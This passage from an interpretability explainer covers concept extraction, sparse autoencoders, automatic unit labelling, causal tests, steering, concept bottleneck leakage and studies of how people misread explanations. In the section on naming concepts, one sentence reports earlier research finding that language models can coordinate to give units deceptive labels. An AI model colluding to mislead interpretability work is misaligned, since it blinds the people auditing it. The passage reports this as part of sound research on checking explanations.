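where the columns of $V$ are the concept directions, the rows of $U$ are the amounts, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For three crops and a layer with three neurons, the result might be:

| Crop | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
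| Zebra on grass | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) reproduce all three rows exactly, since twice the first plus the second is (4, 3, 3). K-means with two clusters would group the stripes with the grass, because their activations are the closest pair, and leave the zebra by itself.

Extracting a concept does not show that the class score depends on it. If the "zebra" score is the first neuron's activation, it equals twice the amount of concept 1 (stripes). Grass is needed to reconstruct the activations but does not affect the score. CRAFT measures importance by multiplying each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1 and running the rest of the network. A concept's score is its total index, the share of the output's variance that remains when the other multipliers are known. In this example, the index is 1 for stripes and 0 for grass.

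When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of image crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. People shown a crop said about three times out of four that it fitted the sub-concept better than the original concept. In another test, people studied explanations of a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, then predicted its answers on new images. People given ACE's explanations were 1.15 times as accurate as people given none, and people given CRAFT's global concepts were 1.38 times as accurate. Adding heatmaps that located each concept raised CRAFT's figure to 1.53. Neither method helped on a harder task with two species of fox.

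Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, pointed out that these methods all solve the same problem under different constraints. The problem is called dictionary learning, with the directions as the dictionary. They compared three versions on the last layer of ResNet-50, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of the three, requires the directions to be at right angles:

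| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of zero amounts | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | One direction per input | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| PCA | Directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |

Instability is how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise. They also recorded how often each concept was the most important one in an image and how accurate the network was on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

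ACE, completeness and CRAFT are now mainly of historical interest. Their tests used image classifiers from the 2010s and at most a few dozen concepts. Most current work on concept discovery uses a fourth kind of dictionary learning, the sparse autoencoder, and studies language models more than image models.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active for any input. For Gemma 2 2B, an open language model with 2,304 numbers per layer, a typical SAE has 73,728 units. If $a$ is the layer's activations, the SAE computes the unit activities $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

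$$z = \sigma(Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = Dz + c$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and training chooses the weights $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \textstyle\sum_i |z_i|\,\big]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards low total unit activity. Many newer versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activities.

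For example, take a layer with two neurons and an SAE with three units, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activations (3, 4) from the first two units with activities of 3 and 4, which gives a penalty of 7λ, or from the third unit alone with an activity of 5, which gives a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) its own unit if many inputs have activations in that direction. In the TCAV example, this direction was the CAV for "striped", but the SAE finds it without any striped examples.

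A unit's direction is its column of $D$. The analyst looks at the inputs that make the unit most active to find out what concept it represents. The analyst can then link the unit to a class using TCAV's directional derivative, with the unit's direction in place of the CAV. In a language model, the "class" can be the next word. The third unit has the same direction as the "striped" CAV, so with the gradient (1, 0.5) its derivative is again 1. Multiplying this by the unit's activity of 5 gives an estimated contribution of 5. The estimate can be wrong if the network is not linear over that range, which is one reason to check it by ablating the unit.

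Another method is to find the units whose average activity differs most between two groups of inputs, such as true and false statements. This links the units to a label in the data, but the model may not use that label. Neither method accounts for the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Do the units beat simpler methods?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined whether SAE units make better probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. If the units represent real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should learn faster from limited or noisy data than one that uses all the raw activations. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary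 methods, then chose again with SAE probes included.

With plentiful data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong. On inputs unlike the training data, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. An earlier study that reported a small advantage for SAEs used a weak comparison. SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 tasks when they could combine information from every word and ordinary probes used only the last one, but on only 8.7% once ordinary probes could combine words too.

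People want more than accuracy from concept discovery. One SAE unit responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of those it flagged in a well-known grammar dataset had been mislabelled as grammatical. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another unit revealed that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues later reproduced both discoveries with logistic regression, but they had first made them using the SAE. They describe their results as one data point about SAEs, not a wholesale critique.

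Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered directions were common ones. This seriously limits SAEs as a discovery method, because an unexpected concept may well be rare.

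They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, keeping every direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic labels for their units, 0.69 against 0.72 on single-unit probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts.

Trained directions still have some advantage over random ones. A turn of 37 degrees leaves room for learning, since a direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained by one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. They present the work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and suggest that new designs should have to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

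### Units that change from run to run

If an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, retraining it from different random weights should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of about 131,000 units were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B. They concluded that the units are a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

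Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each unit reappears across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted two units as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the units were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data as in the main experiment, about 8% were still unstable. Removing many of the unstable units hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's next-word predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable units did much more damage.

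As a group, however, the unstable units occupied nearly the same region of the activations in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found a possible explanation using artificial data, which they generated from 80 unrelated directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but a unit for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run covered the plane with a different set of directions. A concept that varies in two dimensions may therefore have no single correct set of units.

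The evidence for image models is more limited. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an instability of 0.433 for an ordinary SAE on DINOv2, a widely used image model, compared with 0.200 on a small language model. Archetypal SAEs, which are designed to be more stable, scored 0.243 on DINOv2. An ordinary SAE scored 0.068 when every run started from the same directions. Most of the stability therefore came from the shared start, which makes runs agree without showing that their units are right.

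A concept can also end up in several units within one run. Suppose an SAE has a unit for dogs and another for poodles. Representing a poodle with both units takes more activity than using one, so training may add the "dog" direction to the poodle unit, leaving the dog unit silent for poodles. Researchers call this absorption. An analyst who assumes the dog unit covers all dogs would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat poodles as dogs. Near-duplicate units, in contrast, make one concept look like several. In an image model, *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) found separate units for "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl" that picked out similar parts of the same picture. Importance scores for single units can therefore understate a concept's importance, as they do for duplicated features.

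In practice, this means training several SAEs and relying on the units that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such units and, after brief further training, lost almost no reconstruction accuracy. Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so later work proposes alternatives. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each unit's input weights to its direction, which made separate runs on Gemma 2 2B more alike. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to predict from a single run which units will recur. The best predictor was how closely other units' directions crowd around a unit's own. As of late 2026, SAEs remain a standard tool for generating hypotheses about a model, but a single SAE is not good evidence that the model has exactly the concepts it finds.

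### Naming the concepts

Even when a direction is stable and important, people need a name for it before they can use it as an explanation. In the ACE study, 30 people described each group of segments in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names imply different things about the model, since only "human" and "person" suggest that it would respond to somebody seen from behind.

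An SAE has too many units for people to name, so language models name them. In a typical procedure, which Korznikov and colleagues used, one model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description. A second model sees only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the unit, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing scores about 0.5.

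A label that is too broad can easily pass this test. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit labelled "mentions of living rooms" that identified the phrase almost perfectly in English but did not respond to its French translation. Randomly chosen passages seldom mention living rooms in French, so the label could still score close to 1. A better test would include passages that fit the label but might not activate the unit. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies this idea to units whose labels describe a meaning, counting how often they fail to respond when the same sentence is reworded, translated or written in another script.

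Other labels are plainly wrong, such as "names of researchers and scientific authors" for a unit that distinguished Italian places from others with near-perfect accuracy. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) selected units in Gemma 3 that tracked the quality of summaries, then looked up the published labels of 113 of them. Most were about unrelated things such as numbers and code, and only a few, such as "errors and mistakes", concerned judging a text. Some of these labels may be wrong, but others may correctly describe units that respond to the rating the model is about to give.

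Nobody knows how often automatic labels fail in general, because there is no list of correct names to compare them with. High scores are weak evidence that the labels are right. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and many of the labels still scored well. However, very few of the units recurred between runs, and this instability did reveal the problem.

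*DECODE* (2026) describes a tool that collects labels from several language models and points people to the units on which they disagree. Agreement is useful evidence, but models that read the same 15 passages can all make the same mistake. The paper also cites earlier research which found that language models can coordinate to give units deceptive labels. An analyst relying on a label should therefore read passages across the unit's whole range of activity, including weak activations and near misses.

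## Checking by intervention that a concept drives the prediction

To find out whether a concept drives a network's prediction, an analyst has to change the concept and run the network again. People often run together three claims about a concept:

- Readable: a simple classifier can tell from the activations whether the concept is present.
- Sensitive: the class score changes when the activations move in the concept's direction.
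- Causal: the prediction changes when the concept changes in the input and everything else stays the same.

Suppose an analyst asks whether a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. The layer being tested has two neurons, one responding to husky faces and the other to snow. The "husky" score equals the activation of the face neuron, so snow has no effect on it. The analyst's example pictures of snow mostly show sled dogs. The average activations are (3, 4) for these pictures and (0, 0) for random images, so the concept activation vector (CAV) for "snow" is (0.6, 0.8).

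Snow is readable from the activations, because a line easily separates the two sets. The model's score is also sensitive to the CAV. Its gradient is (1, 0) for every picture, so the sensitivity is always 0.6 and the TCAV score is 1. But replacing the snow under a husky with grass moves the activations from (3, 4) to (3, 0) and leaves the model's score at 3, so the claim that snow drives the prediction is false. The dogs in the example pictures are a confound that tilts the "snow" vector towards huskies. Snow pictures without dogs might average (0, 4), which would give a CAV of (0, 1) and a sensitivity of 0.

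### What the concept dataset contributes

Analysts usually use existing datasets with concept labels rather than taking their own pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each dataset. Most of the CAVs detected their concept well, but the two CAVs for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. Part of this difference is probably noise from fitting, since CAVs also vary when only the random images change.

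Explanations that don't use CAVs also changed with the collection of labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a sparse logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels of each image. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. When they labelled 123 neurons by the concept that activated each one most, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They suspect this happens because concepts appear at different frequencies in the two collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend using concept images that resemble the network's training data, though few labelled collections exist.

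They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 on a detection measure that runs up to 100 and adjusts for how common each concept or class is. The five concepts that explained it scored 39.9 (toilet), 18.8 (shower), 12.6 (countertop), 11.1 (bathtub) and 9.6 (screen door). The median was 7.6 across all concepts and 37.5 across scene classes. If a network can recognise a bathroom more reliably than a bathtub, it probably doesn't recognise the bathroom by finding the bathtub first.

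The comparison is somewhat uneven because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of another network's features. But a CAV also comes from a linear classifier, so the warning applies directly to TCAV. If such a classifier can barely detect a concept, the concept isn't readable in the sense above, and we can learn little about the concept from a sensitivity to its vector.

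### Changing the concept in the picture

The direct test of the causal claim is to edit the input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

where $I$ is an image and $do(C=1)$ means that somebody puts the concept into the image and leaves everything else alone. With edited pairs of images, the estimate is just the average difference between the two predictions. For a husky classifier that outputs a probability, the calculation might look like this:

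| Photograph | Original background | Prediction with snow | Prediction without snow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky A | snow | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Husky B | snow | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Poodle C | grass | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Poodle D | grass | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.48 | **0.01** |

Without the edits, an analyst could only compare the two snowy photographs (average 0.925) with the two grassy ones (average 0.045). The difference of 0.88 is almost entirely due to the dogs.

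Goyal and colleagues first tested the idea on drawings of a single bar. The class was the bar's direction and the concept was its colour. In one dataset, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, so the causal effect was 0. But the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. Even tiny sensitivities can produce this score if they are all positive.

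Most photographs are harder to edit than coloured bars. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained an image generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes a class, a concept value and a random code for everything else. In the generator-only method, they produced two images from the same code, one with the concept and one without, and compared the classifier's predictions. In the other method, they started from a real image, inferred its code, generated a version with the concept switched, and compared that with the original. They checked both on datasets where they could also make the edit exactly. The percentages below give the share of images in each of the two classes that had the concept:

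| Dataset | True effect | Generator only | Starting from real images | Unedited comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bathrooms and showers, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms and showers, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In the bathroom and shower photographs, the concept was an object that the researchers had pasted in at a fixed place and size, so these photographs were about as easy to edit as any. The generator-only estimates were close to the true effect, but estimates that started from real images were about half the true effect when the bias was strong.

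Nobody could edit the portraits exactly, so the effect was estimated using generated images. One classifier was trained to tell women from men on data where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For a photograph of a person with glasses, it gave a probability of 0.88 that the person was a woman. The probability fell to 0.40 for the generated version without glasses, so the estimated effect of glasses for that picture was 0.48.

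A generator can inherit the confound it is supposed to remove, for example by drawing a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect on the prediction, and changing a randomly assigned dummy concept should have none. On coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 for the class, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy concept. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but passing both doesn't prove that they are right.

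### Reviews edited by people

For text, people can make the edits. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Paid online workers rewrote the reviews so that only one of four aspects changed (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, a worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster", or remove the mention of lobster, and leave a complaint about the waiter in place. This produced 15,089 texts. Each text then received five labels per aspect (positive, negative or absent) and five ratings of the whole review from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the change the worker intended.

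Abraham and colleagues then trained language models to predict the stars. The true effect of an edit on a model is the difference between its predictions for the two versions:

$$\text{effect} = f\big(x^{C=c'}\big) - f\big(x^{C=c}\big)$$

Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and the prediction of BERT, a language model from 2018, by 1.90 stars. The same change to service raised the human rating by 0.98 stars and BERT's prediction by 1.42, so service affected the model's predictions more than it affected people's ratings.

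Each explanation method estimated these effects without seeing the edited version. The direction error in the table is 0 if the estimated changes in the probabilities of the five star ratings have the same direction as the real changes, and 1 if they are unrelated to them. The size error compares only the sizes of the changes. The combined error measures both direction and size, and lower is better for all three errors.

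| Method, explaining BERT | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Look up a similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The look-up baseline finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts one prediction from the other. It needs no access to the model's internals, yet it had the lowest error in the size of the estimated effect and nearly the lowest error in its direction. TCAV's estimates of direction were no better than random guesses.

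The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV because only the two simple methods were given the direction in which the aspect would change. TCAV's vector for food also separated reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't, so it could not represent a change from bad food to good food. In addition, raw sensitivities had to be used in place of the usual TCAV score. Still, on these reviews the sensitivities were useless for estimating what would happen if the concept changed, which is roughly how many readers interpret a TCAV result.

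Human edits are also an imperfect reference. In 176 cases, two workers independently made the same change to the same review, and the star ratings of their versions sometimes differed, mostly by no more than one star.

### Steering and ablation

Writing thousands of edited reviews is expensive, and some concepts are hard to edit cleanly at all. A cheaper test changes the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a concept's direction to them, and ablation removes whatever part of them lies along it. For activations $a$, a direction $v$ of length 1 and a strength $\alpha$,

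$$a_{\text{steered}} = a + \alpha v, \qquad a_{\text{ablated}} = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

In a language model, the program typically adds or removes a concept's direction at a chosen layer for every word, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the resulting text or word probabilities with the originals. If steering towards "French" makes the model answer in French, that direction is enough to produce the behaviour. If ablating the direction stops the model from answering in French when asked to, the direction is necessary for the behaviour. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the same information may also lie in another direction.

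Both interventions are causal experiments on a direction, and they don't test whether its name is right. In the husky example, the CAV trained on sled dogs gives these scores:

| | Husky in snow | Husky on grass |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 3 |
| Steering towards "snow", $\alpha = 2$ | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Ablating "snow" | 0 | 1.92 |
| Changing the background in the picture | 3 | 3 |

The ablation removed the husky, so an analyst who saw the score drop from 3 to 0 would wrongly conclude that the network relies on snow. The score fell even for the husky on grass, where there was no snow to remove. The ablation also left the snow neuron at −1.44, a value it may never have for a real picture, so the later layers have to extrapolate. Abraham and colleagues warn that careless changes to a model's activations can produce implausible states.

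INLP, one of the methods in the review test, is a form of ablation. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in the activations, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats. Abraham and colleagues needed four or five rounds before new classifiers did no better than chance, so removing a single CAV would have left much of the concept detectable. INLP predicted the direction of the effects about as well as any method for BERT and for RoBERTa, a similar model. For GPT-2 its direction error was 1.00, the same as guessing, so an ablation method that works on one model needs to be checked again on another.

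More recent work often steers models with units from sparse autoencoders. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that used this method to make targeted changes in language models' behaviour. He argues that it works to the extent that a unit contains information about one concept and little else. Research on erasing concepts similarly aims to change one concept without damaging the model's other abilities.

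Side effects are therefore part of the result. If a steered model writes more about snow but can no longer answer arithmetic questions, the intervention probably changed more than the snow concept. It helps to try several strengths, test unrelated tasks, and repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same length. The analyst should also ablate the concept on inputs that don't contain it, where a clean ablation should have almost no effect. This last check would have exposed the bad vector in the husky example.

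### Models that predict through named concepts

With an ordinary network, the analyst has to find a concept's direction before changing it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained networks to predict a list of named concepts and then to predict the answer from that list:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

To grade the severity of arthritis in a knee X-ray, for example, the model first scores ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the grade from those scores. If a doctor sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that score, and the model recomputes the grade.

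Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits $f$ to the true concept labels, sequential training fits it to the scores of a finished $g$, and joint training fits both parts together. They used 36,369 X-rays, and 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species with 112 attributes such as wing colour:

| | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
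|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. It also requires concept labels for the training images, which may take an expert's time.

Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a doctor, so the result shows what a doctor who agreed with those labels could achieve. But when Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels very little weight in joint training on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. In that model, $f$ had learned to use the concept scores as something other than measures of the named concepts.

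In another experiment, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of place in the training images and a different kind in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. The background is less useful for predicting an attribute such as a black wing than for predicting the species, because many species share the attribute and it therefore appears on many backgrounds.

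### Leakage

The case for a bottleneck depends on its scores containing only information about the named concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by training X-ray models with only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the true value had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained bottleneck had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts, so its single score must have carried a lot of other information about the knee, a problem researchers call leakage. With independent training the error was 0.79, which suggests that joint training caused the leakage.

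Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can happen without joint training. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always no, so the concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that saw only the two scores still got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could use small differences between the scores, because a digit that scores 0.03 on "is a 4" looks more like a 4 than one that scores 0.001, even though both scores mean "no".

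*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts, and finds a gap of 19 percentage points. This measure can miss leakage if the model also predicts its concepts badly, because the two effects on accuracy can cancel. Other measures estimate how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the answer than the true ones do, but they can miss models that bypass their concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, which scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

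One way to address leakage is to round every concept score to yes or no before it is passed to the second part of the model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats such models as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits.

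Espinosa Zarlenga makes the opposite reply, that some leakage is necessary. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that sees only an incomplete list can't be accurate. He trained bird classifiers with 22 attributes. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 additional unlabelled numbers in its bottleneck identified 73.3% and predicted the attributes about equally well. Leaky models often stop responding to corrections when the list is incomplete. He prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises wrong answers after every concept has been set to its true value:

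$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\,\big]$$

With this term, correcting the attributes improved the leaky model's accuracy. On average, 4.3 of each species' five largest weights were also among the five largest in the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 when he left the term out.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its named concepts properly, but those concepts don't fully explain its predictions, since the 26 points of extra accuracy come from information that has no name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and says that a partial explanation is still useful. That seems right for a doctor who wants to correct a mistake, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses something it shouldn't, because the unlabelled numbers could contain exactly that. He regards such shortcuts as a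 legitimate worry but a general problem of neural networks. Some researchers also dispute the designs. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that a popular way to recover accuracy, representing each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, tends to increase leakage.

Post-hoc and label-free concept bottleneck models don't require someone to label the concepts in every training image. In the label-free version that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes, a language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, supplies the labels. A new layer learns to predict those labels from an existing network's activations, and a sparse linear classifier then makes the prediction. The concept scores are only as good as CLIP's, which may not reflect what is in the picture. They are also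 continuous, so they can leak information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these versions still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Some post-hoc models match ordinary networks' accuracy by adding a side path that lets information bypass the concepts. In both post-hoc and label-free versions, the new classifier replaces the original network's last step. Correcting a concept therefore shows how the converted model behaves, but the original may have used the same activations differently.

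## What people conclude from global explanations and what should be reported

Readers can draw a false conclusion from a correctly computed chart. Researchers have studied how often this happens by giving people explanations of a model and asking them questions with known answers.

### Data scientists reading importance charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five of them used the SHAP software to explain boosted trees. The other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so its plots show the model itself. Everyone got a printed tutorial, a ranking of the features, a plot for each feature and explanations of single predictions.

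The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38.

| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The 1994 data may not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
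| False ages of 38 | 4 |
| Education entered as two features, which share the importance | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary categories | 3 |
| The same employer listed under three names | 1 |

Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but no more than four noticed any of the problems in how the features had been prepared, the ones the plots could have helped to reveal. On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

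Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They asked what the score axis of the global chart represented, and 1.9% of respondents described it accurately, while another 1.9% were partly accurate. About 48% just repeated the axis title, though they may have understood more than they wrote. Another 48% did not understand the chart, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels.

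Some respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of respondents rated the model ready for deployment.

People who used the GAM read their plots more accurately than people who used SHAP and found the task less demanding. The two tools explained different models and drew their charts differently, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. In an exploratory analysis, people with more experience and people who read the plots more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for plots of single predictions. People who understood those plots better trusted the models less,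 which was appropriate because the models were biased.

### Building a global picture from single predictions

Many people never see a global explanation and have to infer how a model works from the predictions they come across. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested how well this works for people who mostly had no practical knowledge of AI. They gave 40 participants in supervised sessions and 107 online workers a table of loan applications, each with a predicted risk of default. Each cell's colour showed the feature's SHAP value. Participants could load more applications, or invent their own and see the prediction.

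Afterwards, participants answered eight questions about new applications. In six, they chose the predicted risk from five ranges, and in the other two they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. By guessing, they would get about 1.9 right on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

Participants also rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features. The online group's average was already 4.33 before they saw any explanations. It rose to 4.75 after they explored the SHAP values and fell to 3.64 after they saw their test results. In their final rating, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they did right after exploring the explanations.

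The study is stronger evidence that participants were overconfident than that the explanations failed. Every participant saw explanations before taking the test, so the results don't show how much the explanations helped. The test was also demanding, since a person who knew the exact ranking of the features could still put a prediction in the wrong range.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a later experiment, compared explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Its 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI that classified artificial time series, so background knowledge was no help. Participants did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Chromik and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold even when the explanations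 are correct. The experiment also suggests that a method can improve on a technical measure of correctness without visibly helping the people who read its explanations.

### How many concepts people can use

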